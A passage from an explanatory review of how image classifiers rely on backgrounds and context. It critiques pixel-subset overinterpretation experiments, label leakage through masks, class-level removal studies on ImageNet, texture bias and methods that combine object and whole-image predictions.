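In a photograph of a pizza, the subset of pixels followed the plate and the table. In photographs of other subjects, it included bamboo beside a giant panda and sky around traffic lights. Carter and colleagues also mapped the subsets from 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and found them concentrated along the borders. They conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

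Carter and colleagues' own checks on CIFAR-10 weaken this conclusion. The gradient search they used on ImageNet also produced subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, but the original pixel-by-pixel search mostly did not. The one exception was ResNet20, whose pixels were concentrated along the bottom border. They suspected that the cause was how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke ties at random, the pixels shifted towards the centre.

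They reply that both searches do find sufficient subsets. That is true, but a photograph can contain many such subsets, and the search determines which one is found. The border map for ImageNet shows that border pixels can be enough for a confident label, but not that the network normally uses them when the object is visible.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses a different search, which covers large blocks of the picture first and then divides the blocks that matter into smaller ones. The paper cites earlier results in which the pixel subsets this search found almost always lay inside the object's outline or overlapped it. A subset can overlap the object and still lie mostly outside it, but these results hardly suggest a general preference for borders.

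### Real patterns or a quirk of the network

The CIFAR-10 results may reflect real statistical patterns in the dataset that fit into 51 pixels and that people don't notice. Or the search, which tries hundreds of thousands of alterations to each photograph, may find inputs that happen to trigger one particular network.

The subsets depend strongly on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 27.6% of them correctly, and ResNet20 and VGG16 did about as badly. All three were above the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks share some of what they respond to, but not much.

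Carter and colleagues use their retraining experiment to argue that the pixels do more than exploit quirks in the first network's weights. New networks, trained from scratch on the reduced pictures with their true labels, classified reduced test pictures almost as accurately as the original networks had classified full photographs. Carter and colleagues reason that pixels that only exploited such quirks would be useless for training another network.

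#### When the choice of pixels carries the label

This argument does not account for how the test pictures were made. The first network had already classified each full test photograph, and the search then kept the pixels that supported that classification. A new network could learn to recover the first network's answer from which pixels were kept. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and encoding ten classes takes only ten of those choices.

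*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method in which one network selects pixels and a second, trained together with it, classifies the picture from that selection. With a single pixel, the pair reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, so the first network must have recognised the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining a classifier on masked pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the new classifier can learn the code.

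*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) turns this into a definition. A selection leaks the label if, given the selected values, also knowing which method selected them changes the probability of the label. For example, fifty-one bluish pixels could come from a photograph of a ship or an airplane. If the search tends to keep a certain arrangement of them only when the network has classified the image as a ship, the arrangement reveals the label.

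*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* separates the two sources of information:

information in the masked picture = information in the visible pixels once the mask is known + information in the mask − information that the mask would add to the masked picture

Suppose two classes are equally common, one with an object on the left of a blank wall and the other with it on the right, and the mask always covers the object. Once the mask is known, the visible wall adds no information about the class (0 bits), but the mask's position identifies the class (1 bit). If the mask is a recognisable grey, the picture shows its position, so the last term is 0. The total is 1 bit, so a retrained network can classify every image correctly without seeing an object.

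The same study trained a ResNet-18 on only the CIFAR-10 masks, as black-and-white maps with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. Masks can therefore reveal a lot about the class, but these came from different pixel-ranking methods than the one Carter and colleagues used, so the result doesn't measure how much their subsets reveal.

#### Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels

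The appendix of Carter and colleagues contains more direct evidence. They trained each type of network on pixels chosen by each of the others:

| Chosen by | Chooser's accuracy on full photographs | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the patterns are valid for any architecture. But ResNet20 got 94.9% right with the 51 pixels that ResNet18 had chosen, compared with only 92.5% when it learned from full photographs. It is hard to see how removing 95% of the picture could help, unless the choice of pixels reveals the stronger network's answer.

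As a precaution, the researchers searched for pixels that supported the predicted class rather than the true one, so that the pixels wouldn't reveal the true label of misclassified photographs. But the predicted class is right for 92% to 95% of the photographs, so leaking it is almost as useful as leaking the true label. To help measure the leak, one could train a network on the positions of the pixels alone and count how often the new networks repeat the first network's mistakes.

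#### What random pixels show

Random pixels can't leak the label, because their choice doesn't depend on the picture. In CIFAR-10, new networks still got 50% to 54% right with 5% of the pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues kept 10% and retrained Inception v3:

| Training and test pictures | Correct first guess | Correct class among first five |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | 77.2% | 93.5% |
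| Chosen 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

Top-1 accuracy was only 7 points higher with the pixels chosen by the search than with random pixels, and top-5 accuracy was higher with the random pixels. A leak would produce this pattern, because the chosen pixels support a single answer and provide little information about the right class when that answer is wrong. With ResNet-50, the advantage of the chosen pixels likewise shrank from 10.0 points in top-1 accuracy to 1.4 in top-5.

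So a random tenth of the pixels does contain a lot of information about the class. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the sample amounts to a coarse version of the whole photograph, including the object. This finding is therefore not evidence that the network uses the background.

In MIT CSAIL's *Nonsense can make sense to machine learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The results with random pixels support part of that claim, but the 92% to 95% in the retraining experiment cannot support it, because an unknown share of it comes from the search. Whatever the cause, the original networks confidently labelled pictures that were 95% grey, which a classifier working as intended would not do.

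### Ensembles and missing pixels

Since one network's pixel subset rarely works for another, Carter and colleagues expected several networks combined to need more pixels. When they averaged the scores of five ResNet18 networks, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1% and the subsets became larger.

The paper counts larger subsets as an improvement because people recognised more when they saw more pixels. But people identified only 19% of images correctly from 5% of the pixels, so enlarging a subset from, say, 2.5% to 5% wouldn't make it recognisable. A larger subset could also just combine several patterns that are each meaningless to people.

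The second remedy was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to grey during both training and testing. It also produced larger subsets, and it changed accuracy as follows:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar damage | New photographs of the same classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% → 91.0% | 69.4% → 75.5% | 84.0% → 81.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% → 94.2% | 75.1% → 80.4% | 88.9% → 86.3% |
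| VGG16 | 93.7% → 91.1% | 74.1% → 80.4% | 86.2% → 81.0% |

Carter and colleagues emphasise the gain of about 6 points on damaged photographs, but accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points on the 2,000 new, undamaged photographs in the last column. Input dropout therefore seems to make networks more tolerant of damage, but this does not mean it teaches them to recognise the object.

### Newer networks and newer searches

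Kelly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's original label, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 networks. The average was 5.0% of the picture for a very large ConvNeXt, 5.4% for EVA Giant, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, and 23.9% for Inception v3. Carter and colleagues had found an average of 9.1% for Inception v3, even though they required 90% confidence rather than just the same label. Carter's team used only photographs the network was already sure about, which explains part of the difference, but subset sizes from different searches are not comparable.

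The pixel sets differed in position as well as size. The average overlap between sets from the best networks of five types was 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but they also point out that a network with small sets handles mostly blank pictures well, which is a kind of robustness. The large ConvNeXt's smaller sets could therefore mean that it overfits more than Inception v3 or that it is better at handling missing pixels, and set size alone can't show which.

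The size of the pixel subset doesn't reliably identify mistakes either. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. On ImageNet, Kelly and colleagues found that the subsets for misclassified photographs were larger, by 2.6% of the picture after allowing for differences between networks.

Two methods change what the search has to preserve or remove. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for pixels that preserve a chosen part of the network's internal description of the picture, and different parts need different pixels. *DD-CAM* (2026) leaves the picture intact and searches for a minimal set of internal units that preserves the prediction, in six CNNs and two vision transformers. This avoids grey pixels, but it doesn't separate object from context, because units in the later layers of a CNN often respond to both.

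## Why some classes survive removal and others do not

The experiments so far changed different things in the photographs and were designed to answer different questions, so a class can stand out in one experiment but not in another. The table compares the experiments that have results for individual classes. It leaves out ImageNet-9 because Xiao and colleagues report only averages over nine groups.

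| Study | What changed | Question | Context end | Object end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues | one of several objects inpainted | Does the object affect its own score more than its neighbours do? | mouse, keyboard, sink, tennis racket | zebra, elephant, giraffe |
| Moayeri and colleagues, RIVAL10 | noise on the object or the background | Which noise does more harm? | ship, bird | none named |
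| Moayeri and colleagues, Hard ImageNet | object greyed out or covered | Is the context enough? | fifteen classes as a group, including volleyball and snorkel | none named |
| Fatima and colleagues | object inpainted | Is the context enough? | volleyball, snorkel, basketball, bearskin, gondola, yellow lady's slipper and five others | nine dog breeds, box turtle |
| Karjauv | solid mask over the object | Does any background cell get the label? | web site, volleyball, basketball, bearskin, yellow lady's slipper | none named |
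| Neuhaus and colleagues | nothing (real photographs of a cue without the object) | Is the cue enough? | flagpole, bookshop, Band Aid, gondola | none named |
| Carter and colleagues | all but a few pixels greyed out | How few pixels are enough? | not measured (fewest pixels: bearskin, bath towel) | not measured (most pixels: English foxhound, bee eater) |

Most of these tests measured whether the networks could predict the label from context alone. None measured accuracy class by class with only the object visible, so it remains unclear which classes the networks can recognise without context.

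### Where the lists agree

Volleyball appears at the context end in three studies. Snorkel appears in two, as do basketball, bearskin, yellow lady's slipper and gondola.

Karjauv used the same validation photographs and boxes as Fatima and colleagues, so their agreement on basketball, bearskin and yellow lady's slipper is weaker evidence than it looks.

The evidence for volleyball and snorkel is stronger because both classes appear on two lists made with different methods. Hard ImageNet includes them because of workers' judgements of a network's features in training photographs, while Fatima and colleagues tested a different network on validation photographs. Fatima and colleagues list 11 classes at the context-dependent end, and Hard ImageNet has 15 classes. If both lists were drawn at random from 1,000 classes, they would share 0.165 classes on average, and the chance of sharing two or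 more would be about 1%.

Most of Hard ImageNet's classes are still missing from the other lists. This may not be a contradiction, since Fatima and colleagues and Karjauv each name only a few classes. But the methods can also disagree because they measure different things. For Llama 3.2, goggles mattered a great deal once the skis were removed, but no cue made much difference while the skis were visible. Noise tests differ again, because they compare two kinds of damage, and the label can change under both.

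### A simple model

A network's score for a class is a sum over object cells and context cells, which suggests a simple way to think about these differences. Assume that a class's lead over its nearest rival also splits into two parts:

lead = object part + context part

The object part is how much more the object raises the score of the right class than that of the rival class. The context part is the same difference for the surroundings. If removing the object or the context deletes only its own part, the classifier still picks the right class over the rival when the remaining part is positive.

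This assumption does not hold for real networks. Object cells contain some context, a blank area can bias the network toward one class, and the web and the mask in the garden spider photograph may have had an effect only in combination. The numbers below are invented.

| Photograph | Nearest rival | Object part | Context part | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball on its court | volleyball | 2 | 5 | 7 |
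| The same court without the ball | volleyball | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Basketball in front of a volleyball net | volleyball | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Chihuahua in a living room | papillon | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same room without the dog | papillon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chihuahua in front of a volleyball net | volleyball | 6 | −8 | −2 |

The classifier still predicts "basketball" when the ball is removed because few other classes share the court's hoop and markings. A living room may make "Chihuahua" more likely than "canoe", but it raises the likelihood of "papillon", another dog breed, just as much. Without the dog, the classifier has no basis for choosing between breeds, and it may predict the sofa instead.

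A classifier can still mislabel a Chihuahua on another background even though the class has a context part of zero. In front of a volleyball net, the closest competing class is no longer another breed, and the net affects the prediction more than the dog does. Fatima and colleagues found a similar effect when they pasted dogs onto backgrounds from the classes they ranked as most dependent on context.

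### Small and off-centre objects

Fatima and colleagues found only a weak tendency for classes with smaller objects to keep their label more often after removal, which suggests that size is not the main reason labels survive. The correlation with position was also weak.

Under the model, object size should matter a lot when a misleading background competes with the object, and much less when the object is gone. If each of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50's last grid contributes equally, shrinking an object from 12 cells to 3 cuts the object's part of the class score to a quarter but raises the context's part by only 24%. If the context's part was zero to begin with, adding more cells of the same kind won't make it positive.

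The experiments fit both predictions. When Fatima and colleagues shrank pasted objects, random backgrounds did more harm. This is evidence from an intervention, because the researchers set the size themselves, but it is an average over 1,000 classes. The only evidence linking size to the difference between volleyballs and Chihuahuas is the weak correlation, and howler monkeys and patios are large.

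Annotations of unedited photographs also suggest that size is only a moderate problem. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical ones of the same class, and to mark which of 16 factors differed. "Typical" meant the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then chose one main factor per photograph and compared error rates:

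error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / error rate on all photographs

A network that gets 20% of all photographs wrong and 40% of those with an unusual texture has an error ratio of 2 for texture. Across many networks, the ratios were highest for texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and objects partly blocked from view. Smaller objects ranked near the middle, and photographs that differed mainly in their background were among the easier ones.

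Backgrounds may still be harmful. A photograph that differs mainly in its background from those easiest for the ResNet-50 to classify probably shows the object clearly.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that annotators marked dogs as smaller than usual less often than other objects, and as having a different background more often. Both findings fit the dog breeds' position at the object end, which makes it harder to tell whether size or background is responsible, or whether the similarity of the breeds alone explains it.

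### Settings that belong to one class

A label should survive removal of the object if the setting seldom occurs with any other class. Basketball courts, potter's workshops and bobsled runs all fit this explanation, but a distinctive setting is easy to find once one knows which classes survived. A proper test needs a measure of how distinctive each setting is that doesn't depend on the removal results.

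The accuracy of a network trained only on backgrounds, like the one Zhu and colleagues built, would show how much the background reveals about each class. Comparing it with the accuracy of ordinary networks tested on backgrounds alone would show how much of the difference between classes comes from the photographs and how much from what the networks learned to use.

Networks also do not always come to depend on an informative setting. When Plumb and colleagues varied how often pairs of objects appeared together in training, the network hardly came to depend on the partner object in 5 of 13 pairs. In the additive model, this could happen if the object is so easy to recognise that learning anything else no longer helps the network in training.

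A comparison of dogs and fungi is more direct, though it compares whole datasets rather than individual classes. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, trained one small ConvNeXt on full photographs and another on crops around the object. With crops, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.5% for dog breeds but fell from 47.6% to 45.0% for species of fungi. They suggest that cropping removes useful evidence for fungi because fungi are tied to particular environments and several specimens of the same species often grow together.

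The difference between dogs and fungi is in the direction the model predicts, since a pine forest may help tell two mushrooms apart, while a living room can't help tell two dog breeds apart. However, cropping also enlarges the object, which may account for most of the benefit for dogs, and the program that drew the boxes was less accurate on fungi. SigLIP2, a vision-language model that Janouskova and colleagues used without further training, was slightly less accurate on dog breeds when the images were cropped (83.9%, down from 84.4%).

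### Rival classes that look alike

Dog breeds make up 12% of ImageNet's classes, so ten classes chosen at random would include about one. Nine of the ten classes that Fatima and colleagues name are dog breeds. Chance can't explain that, but the correlation doesn't isolate the cause, because dogs also differ from other classes in size and setting.

Isolating the effect of the class list requires changing the list while keeping the photographs the same. Xiao and colleagues did this to explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds than networks trained on nine groups. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each group, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs with 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels. They suspected that a network trained to distinguish 16 kinds of dog must rely more on the dog itself, because the kinds share their backgrounds.

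The gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds was 13.3 points with 144 labels, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine. Accuracy on unedited photographs also fell. The small improvement in the gap is uncertain, because with 4,050 test images the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 1 point, not counting chance differences between training runs.

Finer labels therefore do little to stop a dog on an insect's background from being mistaken for an insect. They may still explain why the breed is hard to guess once the dog is gone. The test images have only group labels, so confusing two breeds doesn't count as an error, and the experiment can't detect the effect that the model predicts for Chihuahuas.

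The inpainted photographs of Fatima and colleagues would be better suited to testing whether the background is evidence for a dog. One could count how often the classifier still predicts any dog breed after the Chihuahua has been removed. If the rate is high, the living room is evidence for a dog and only the breed is in doubt; otherwise, the room is weak evidence for a dog of any breed.

#### Similar and dissimilar rivals in RIVAL10

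In a more recent experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Interpretable but Fragile?*) expanded RIVAL10's ten classes with ten ImageNet classes that were either similar or dissimilar to them. A language model proposed the additions, and the researchers measured the distances between classes using a ResNet-50's features.

They then generated pictures with BigGAN, a program that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and changed the numbers slightly, which alters the whole picture. The table gives the share of pictures that DenseNet-161, a CNN, labeled differently after the change.

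| Strength of the disturbance | Ten original classes | With ten dissimilar classes | With ten similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 1.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 3.39% |
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.12% | 6.68% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.18% | 9.07% |
| 0.8 | 0.16% | 0.29% | 8.51% |

Both enlarged sets have twenty classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. A ResNet-50 gave a similar result in a test that changed attributes of the generated objects. Zhang and colleagues flipped each of 18 attributes with 20% probability and took the network's most common prediction over 1,000 versions of a picture. This prediction reliably matched the original label for every picture with five dissimilar classes added, and for 86% of pictures with five similar classes added.

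The additive model predicts this, because a similar rival class leaves the correct class a smaller lead, which a smaller change can reverse. But the experiment disturbed object and background together, so it is evidence about similar rivals and not about context. If the test pictures included the added classes, some of the increase may also come from those classes being hard to classify even without similar rivals.

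Close rivals also can't fully explain which labels survive removal. Basketball and volleyball are obvious rivals that share gyms, players and spectators, yet both labels survive. A hoop or a net is apparently enough to tell them apart, while most living rooms contain nothing that distinguishes one breed from another.

### Default answers and unequal class sizes

A label can survive removal because the network gives it to almost any image. This is probably most common when one class has far more training photographs than the others, since guessing that class is then usually right.

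Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, tested this with eight collections of plant photographs. They trained four CNNs on whole photographs and then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre, enlarged to the usual input size. In four collections, accuracy on the patches was well above chance:

| Collection | Classes | Random guessing | Whole photographs | Patches |
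|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava (leaf diseases) | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |

In the other four, the patches scored between 0 and 8 points above chance.

WeedCrop looks extremely dependent on context, because the networks lost only about 1 point of accuracy when they were given almost none of the photograph. Dalal and colleagues then balanced the test sets by discarding photographs until every class had the same number. Two of the four networks fell to 50% accuracy on WeedCrop. Those two networks' precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, averaged about 25% over the two labels.

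Those are the figures for a network that gives every patch the same label. It is right half the time, so the label it uses has a precision of 50%. The label it never uses counts as 0%, so the average of the two is 25%. The network therefore scored 91% originally because its default answer happened to match a very common class. The other two networks stayed above chance, so they had learned something from the patches.

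On DeepWeeds, all four networks fell to about chance. Even before balancing, their average hit rate over the nine classes was close to 11%, which is what a network gets if it finds every photograph of one class and none of the other eight. On OpenSprayer, all four networks stayed above chance after balancing. On Cassava, one network was clearly above chance and others were at or below it.

Even in OpenSprayer, some of the remaining accuracy may come from the plants themselves, since a centre patch often shows part of the object and a corner patch may too. Dalal and colleagues also balanced each test set only once. Because the rarest class has few photographs, choosing a different sample could change the result somewhat.

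Balancing the test set changes only the measurement. It reveals a default answer but doesn't show that unequal class sizes in the training data caused it. Testing that would require retraining the networks on balanced datasets and seeing whether the default answers disappear.

The number of images per class probably doesn't explain the differences within ImageNet, because it is similar for all classes. It could matter more in COCO, which is much less balanced, with a person in more than half of its photographs.

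The way researchers damage a picture can still produce default answers in ImageNet, as happened with mazes and crossword puzzles. Basketball, bearskin and volleyball did well with both a solid mask and inpainting, and the same label is unlikely to be the default answer for both methods. But the studies don't report how often these labels appeared on damaged photographs of other classes, so default answers can't be ruled out.

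### Texture and shape

A different explanation starts from texture bias, a preference for texture, such as fur or scales, over the outline of the object. Experiments, the best known by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in 2018, suggested that CNNs trained on ImageNet have this bias. Researchers had long assumed that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) recounts.

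Texture bias could make classifiers rely more on backgrounds, because water, grass and gravel are textures that fill many cells of the grid, while a thin object such as a snorkel has an informative shape but little surface. If so, objects with a distinctive texture should be least affected by removing the context. Zebras and giraffes in COCO fit this prediction, but elephants lack a distinctive pattern and were affected just as little, so these examples are inconclusive.

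Dai and colleagues argue that networks have no fixed preference, and that a feature matters when it separates a class from its rivals. They trained small networks on sets of four ImageNet classes and changed the rivals of one class at a time:

| Class | Rivals in one set | Rivals in the other set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | cat, dog, lion (all hairy) | hippopotamus, walrus, sea lion (not hairy) | texture mattered more in the other set |
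| Fox | husky, wolf, golden retriever (similar shape) | rabbit, horse, bear (different shape) | shape mattered more in the other set |
| Lion | bear, rabbit, monkey (different shape) | cheetah, tiger, cat (different texture) | texture mattered more than shape in the other set |

Dai and colleagues measured a feature's importance by smoothing away texture or blurring edges, then dividing the remaining accuracy by the original. If recognition of pigs falls from 90% to 60%, the result is 0.67. A lower number means the feature was more important. The lion result was less clear in the set with different shapes. Slightly blurring the edges reduced accuracy more than slightly smoothing the texture, but strong smoothing reduced it more than strong blurring. Dai and colleagues attribute this reversal to the new edges that heavy blurring creates.

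This experiment changed the classes that a single class had to be distinguished from, and its result supports the idea that the network learns differences between classes rather than complete descriptions of them. However, each task had only 50 validation photographs, or about 12 per class if the classes were equal in size, and the paper shows the results only as curves. Smoothing a photograph can also remove the texture of the grass behind the pig, so part of the effect may have come from the background.

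A connection between texture bias and the classes that survive removal is plausible but untested. None of the studies in the first table changed the texture of a class's surroundings while keeping their layout. *ImageNet-X* reports a high error ratio for texture, but that result concerns objects with an unusual texture and rests on correlation.

### Objects that the boxes missed

The least interesting explanation is that the object was still there. It predicts that the label should disappear once every instance is gone.

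Xiao and colleagues checked ImageNet-9's background-only test images by hand and discarded those that still showed the class, for example because only one of two dogs had a bounding box. Networks still scored well above chance on the remaining images. Leftover objects are therefore not needed to explain background-only accuracy in general, but they could explain it for particular classes.

The results for yellow lady's slipper and bearskin are still the most clearly open to doubt. Those for volleyball and snorkel are more reliable because Hard ImageNet has new outlines of all the objects, although its removal results are averages over fifteen classes, not separate figures for each class.

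Erasing every remaining flower and hat and running the network again would test the suspicion.

### Is it a fault to use the context?

Whether these classes' reliance on context is a problem depends on what the classifier is for. The argument against using context is that it may be different where the classifier is used. A network that has learned to recognise courts instead of balls will fail in a sports shop, and testing it on familiar photographs won't reveal this. Xiao and colleagues add that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs, so networks seem to use the background more than they have to.

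They also point out that people use context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. In their image-by-image count, the network needed the background in about 35% of photographs and was misled by it in about 3%, so discarding the context would do more harm than good on ordinary photographs. However, these photographs have backgrounds similar to those in training. When the backgrounds differ, they can mislead the network more often than they help.

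The same paper does not settle why networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate when given only backgrounds. Their higher accuracy on ImageNet may depend on using the background, or their training may cause a reliance on it that better training could remove.

Janouskova and colleagues go further in defending context, objecting to treating every frequent pairing of object and background as a spurious correlation. Some pairings are useful. A forest, for example, can help a classifier identify a bear whose markings are hidden. But relying on the background could also make it mistake a cheetah photographed after a snowfall for a snow leopard. They propose that a classifier judge the object and the whole photograph separately, then choose between the two answers.

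#### Choosing between the object and the whole photograph

A detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without using class information, and gives each box an objectness score. The classifier then labels every box and the whole photograph. For each box, the method multiplies the objectness score by the classifier's confidence, and it keeps the box with the highest product. For the whole photograph, it multiplies the classifier's confidence by the highest objectness score of any box, then uses the label with the larger of the two products.

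Suppose one box has an objectness of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.5, and another has an objectness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. The products are 0.35 and 0.54, so the second box represents the object. If the classifier is 60% confident about the whole photograph, the photograph's product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is lower than 0.54, so the final label comes from the box. At 95% confidence, the product would be 0.67, and the final label would come from the whole photograph.

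These results are for a small ConvNeXt with only its usual ImageNet training. The last column shows the results of cutting out the centre of the photograph without using a detector.

| Test photographs | Whole photograph | Object box | Combined | Centre only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
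| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and places) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The combination never did worse than the whole photograph, and on ordinary images it did better than either source alone, though by only 1 point. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the general benefit of combining two predictions. On ImageNet-A, adding the context back lowered the score by more than 4 points compared with the object box.

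The last column weakens the case that the gains elsewhere came from removing the background. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre gave 11.8 of the 13.6 points gained with the object box, so most of the improvement may come from enlarging the object. On ImageNet-A, it gave only 3.4 of 19.6 points, so finding the object clearly mattered.

Hard ImageNet is the most relevant test for the classes that survive removal. The network correctly labelled 610 of its 750 photographs from the whole image and 573 from the object box. But the detector often chose the wrong object, and a box around a swimmer can still lead to the label "snorkel", so it is unclear whether the network recognises most of these objects without their surroundings. If it can, these classes are among those it can identify from either the object or its context. SigLIP2's accuracy fell much further on the same collection, from 74.4%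 to 57.3%.

Janouskova and colleagues blame the detector. When they gave it the name of the object to look for, the combined method scored higher than classifying the whole photograph, by 0.8 points in one version and 4.1 in another. That name isn't available in practice, because it is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

The method also has no output for a missing object. Given a photograph of a rink without a puck, the classifier may label the whole scene "hockey puck" with high confidence, and the combined method can return that label. This is a reasonable guess for someone sorting sports photographs, but it is an error for someone who needs to know whether there is a puck on the ice, and better use of the context won't correct it.
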